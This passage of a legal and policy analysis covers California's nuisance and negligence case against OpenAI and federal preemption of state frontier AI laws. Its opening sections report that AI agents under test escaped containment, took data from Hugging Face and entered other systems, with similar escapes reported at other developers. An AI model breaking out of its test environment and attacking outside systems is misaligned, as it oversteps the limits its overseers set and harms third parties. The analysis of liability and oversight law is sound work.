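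An injunction may matter more than any of these sums. SB 53 provides for penalties but gives the attorney general no express power to ask a court to change how a developer tests its models. The law also says its duties are "cumulative" and don't limit existing remedies, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that following SB 53 protects it from these claims.

### Does public nuisance fit?

Public nuisance suits against large companies have had mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, despite knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought judges should not use nuisance law to make policy for an industry.

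Florida also called ChatGPT a public nuisance in an earlier suit, an approach that The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls unusual. California's claim is closer to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory leaking fumes, because it concerns something OpenAI did on its own computers that spread to others. Florida's suit concerns a product that people chose to use.

California's claim is weaker on the number of people affected. The agents took a limited amount of data from Hugging Face and entered a few other systems, and OpenAI says none of its customers' data was involved. The state has to persuade the court that the threat to everyone else was real enough to count. The 80 other incidents help because repeated failures are better evidence of a continuing danger than a single one.

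The other obvious claim is negligence, which Hugging Face could bring itself. It would have to prove that it suffered a loss because OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Companies that only lost business while Hugging Face dealt with the attack would probably get nothing. In 2019, in litigation over a gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held that businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence.

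### What the court must decide

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Its best evidence is the series of warnings in May, June and early July, and OpenAI's decision to resume testing after the outage. OpenAI can point out that nobody had seen such an attack before, and even Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "very weird and unprecedented". But negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. A company that gives hacking tasks to agents that have already escaped once can foresee that they might hack a real system.

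The people who restarted the tests were not the ones who saw the early signs, but that may not help OpenAI, because courts usually treat what employees learn through their work as known to the company. Otherwise, a large company could reduce its liability by keeping its teams from talking to each other.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, but they can still dispute foreseeability and causation in other ways. OpenAI could argue that flaws in Hugging Face's software and credentials that users had left exposed online helped the agents get in. That might reduce what OpenAI owes in a negligence case, but it would not by itself remove OpenAI's liability if the company's own carelessness had led to the attack. The state would still need to show that better containment or monitoring would probably have stopped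 it.

The standard of care is harder to establish because no statute or settled custom specifies how securely a company must test a model that can hack. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. This supports Pusateri's point that the whole industry has the problem, but it is not a complete defence, because American courts have held since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that an entire industry can be careless.

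The court could judge OpenAI partly by how burdensome precautions would have been. Stopping the test on June 27 would have delayed some research by days or weeks. Cutting the test computers off from every outside network would have been more burdensome, because the agents needed to install software to do their tasks. OpenAI has since restricted internet access and built more isolated test environments, which suggests that both were feasible. But California's rules of evidence generally don't allow a plaintiff to use later improvements to prove earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

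If the state wins, the judge will have to turn "adequate safeguards" into instructions that engineers can follow, such as how quickly someone must respond to an alert and who has the authority to stop a test. Those instructions would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and smaller developers would have a strong indication of what a court expects of them, but no duty to follow it until they were sued too.

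## Can states keep these duties if Congress acts?

States can keep these duties if Congress sets a minimum standard and lets states go further, but not if it bars states from regulating the same subjects. As of early December 2026, Congress has done neither, so the California, New York and Illinois laws stand. President Trump's administration has pressed states to drop or weaken AI laws, sometimes successfully, but it can't void a state statute by itself.

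### Ceilings and floors

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes a valid federal law prevail over a conflicting state law. Congress can choose how much state law to displace. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place and displaces weaker ones.

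Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. What happens to that rule depends on what Congress requires and on which kind of preemption it chooses:

| Federal rule | Audits in Illinois under a ceiling | Audits in Illinois under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | None | Yearly |
| An audit every two years | Every two years | Yearly |
| An audit every six months | Every six months | Every six months |

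The choice makes no difference if the federal rule is stricter than the state's. It matters most if Congress bars state rules without replacing them. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have come close to that, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### What the administration can do without Congress

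On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to contest state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force will challenge state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are overridden by federal regulations, or are otherwise illegal.

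An executive order directs federal officials and does not repeal state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officers. The task force therefore has to sue and persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids the state's rule. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airline deregulation, where Congress itself prohibited states from regulating fares and routes.

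The White House had more success with a letter that Utah's legislators were free to ignore. In February 2026 it told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so he will be in the Senate next year.

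In its legislative framework of March 20, the administration asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and control over their own use of AI. The administration also opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

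On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as impliedly preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation, Broadband Breakfast reports. Implied preemption applies when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. But a policy statement is only the agency's opinion, and courts decide for themselves whether a conflict exists. It's hard to see a conflict with SB 53, since the FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices and SB 53 also prohibits false statements.

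### What the courts have ruled

Colorado changed its law before any court ruled on it. Its 2024 act required developers of certain AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later. LexisNexis (2026) calls the department's move the administration's first formal challenge to a state AI law since the order. The department argued that the act violated equal protection because it exempted AI tools that promote diversity. On May 14, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement.

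That argument would not work against the frontier laws, which don't deal with discrimination. The department's complaint also did not mention the act's effects on other states, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out, although the order had suggested interstate commerce as one of the grounds.

In a second case, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images from ordinary photographs. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, and the company appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling favors Minnesota but does not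 address whether states may regulate AI developers.

### The House texts

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI. But testing for weapons uplift and controlling AI agents inside a company happen during development, so the draft would have removed state power over the stage where these duties mostly apply.

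Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as "federalized", but that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the draft could preempt all three laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

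The authors then split the draft into several bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b), in the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and assessments, and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft's bar, section 9 has no expiry date. Its savings clauses preserve a state's power to:

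- adopt or enforce "generally applicable laws" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers"
- regulate those who deploy or use AI, provided that developers get no substantive obligations on "model development, training, evaluation, or release"
- protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI
- govern the state's own purchase and use of AI

The first clause would protect lawsuits like California's against OpenAI, because unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to every business.

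The bill doesn't define "new", and Illinois's audit rule could depend on it. If "new" means adopted after the federal act, Illinois keeps its rule, since it enacted it in July 2026. If it means additional to the federal duties, Illinois loses any requirements that go beyond the federal audit. The words "adopt or enforce" slightly favour the second reading, because a ban on enforcement most naturally covers existing laws. But Congress could have included "enforce" to deal with states that pass a forbidden law anyway.

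Section 9(b)'s three subjects also leave out the strongest measures: a duty to take reasonable care, a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, and a power to shut a model down. Read literally, the section could void Illinois's audit requirement while letting California pass the duty of care that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would block the mandatory assessments and 48-hour reporting deadline in California's November recommendations, but perhaps not the emergency shutdown power.

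Developers would argue that such laws are impliedly preempted because they obstruct the federal scheme. They could cite the second savings clause, which seems to rest on the assumption that states won't regulate model development at all. A state could reply that Congress listed three subjects and that courts should apply the list as written.

The incident-reporting subject has the opposite problem. It covers incidents involving any "AI model", but the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. So a state could not require the developer of a specialised biological design model to report the theft of the model's weights, and the federal act wouldn't require it either.

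### The proposals for a floor

On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would turn section 9(b) from a ceiling into a floor.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and provide for civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs, a Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said it leaves room for states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Neither outline had become bill text by the end of November.

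A federal floor requires a way to decide whether state or federal law is more protective. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, so the federal deadline would presumably replace it. The comparison would be harder if a state required reports within 24 hours but capped fines at $100,000, a tenth of the federal maximum. A court comparing the two laws clause by clause would keep the state's deadline but not its fine. A court comparing them as a whole might strike down the entire state law because a small fine makes the deadline easy to ignore. Comparing clause by clause would preserve more state law, but developers would have to work out which parts of each statute still applied.

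### Compelled speech

Even if Congress does nothing, a developer could challenge the state laws under the Constitution. In the Colorado case, xAI argued that the law's disclosure duties violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The frontier laws depend on disclosure even more than Colorado's law did.

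Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this lenient test to notices about abortion that California required in pregnancy centres. The most difficult precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court that covers the state held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

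A developer would say that a frontier AI framework is similar, because it forces a company to give its opinion on the disputed question of how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. The state would answer that thresholds, test results and security measures are facts about a product, more like a chemical plant's safety plan than a view on hate speech, and could add that the developer chooses what its framework promises. If a court still applied its strictest test, the state would have to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths is clearly compelling, so the dispute would be over whether confidential reports to officials could achieve as much.

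### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against other states' businesses or burden their trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid only if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. xAI claimed that Colorado's act failed this test and regulated conduct outside the state, since it applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident.

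The states' best precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, though nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. It rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

A developer could argue that the case is different because California was regulating pork sold in California, whereas SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, possibly in another state. California can reply that several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. The New York and Illinois laws are safer from this argument because they require a link to the state.

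Congress can authorise state laws that would otherwise burden interstate commerce too much, if it does so clearly. A federal floor that expressly preserved stricter state laws would therefore help states defend those laws against a commerce challenge. It would not help against a compelled-speech challenge, because the First Amendment also limits Congress. A developer could bring the same compelled-speech challenge against the FRONTIER Act's own disclosure duties.

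### One standard or several

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues for a single national standard. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. It also covers AI laws of every kind, so it provides little evidence about the effects of three laws that apply to a few very large companies.

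The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress has usually had one of three aims when it preempted state technology laws: to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the rest, or to use federal expertise. Fragmentation is a weak argument for preempting these duties for now, because the three states share a definition of catastrophic risk, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours can generally meet the ordinary deadline in each. But later states may differ more. Connecticut has already added narrower duties on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers (Tam, *United States*).

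The second aim is a better argument for preemption, since a company can't easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, and Ohio's voters have no say in California's laws. The third is also strong, because only the federal government can check a model's answers against classified nuclear weapons data. But Congress could also use that expertise to set minimum requirements and let states add their own.

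The states' main argument is that they have acted and Congress hasn't. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) presents California's November recommendations as a response to Washington leaving AI companies to police themselves. State laws also let legislators learn from each other's mistakes. New York and Illinois adopted a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and the FRONTIER Act copied it, along with most of the states' definition of catastrophic risk. If Congress had imposed its moratorium in 2025, it would have had fewer state provisions to draw on.

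In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed even a temporary, three-year bar, warning that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws. The June draft allowed state laws on use and deployment, but a company could claim that a rule about how an agent behaves in use actually regulates how its developer trained it. Even if the state won, the lawsuits could delay its law for much of the three years.

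### What the midterms change

A pure ceiling now looks unlikely to pass. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject a pure ceiling and is drafting a testing and audit bill that includes a floor, Broadband Breakfast reports.

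Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a federal floor. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats are four short. Trump, who asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in his framework, could also veto the bill. If every member voted, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. A floor would therefore probably need Trump's signature, and he may ask for limits on state law in return.

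If Congress deadlocks, the states can keep legislating. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they gained full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. None of those five states has a law like SB 53, but their attorneys general can already sue developers under general consumer protection law, and the FRONTIER Act would let them opt in to enforcing federal duties.
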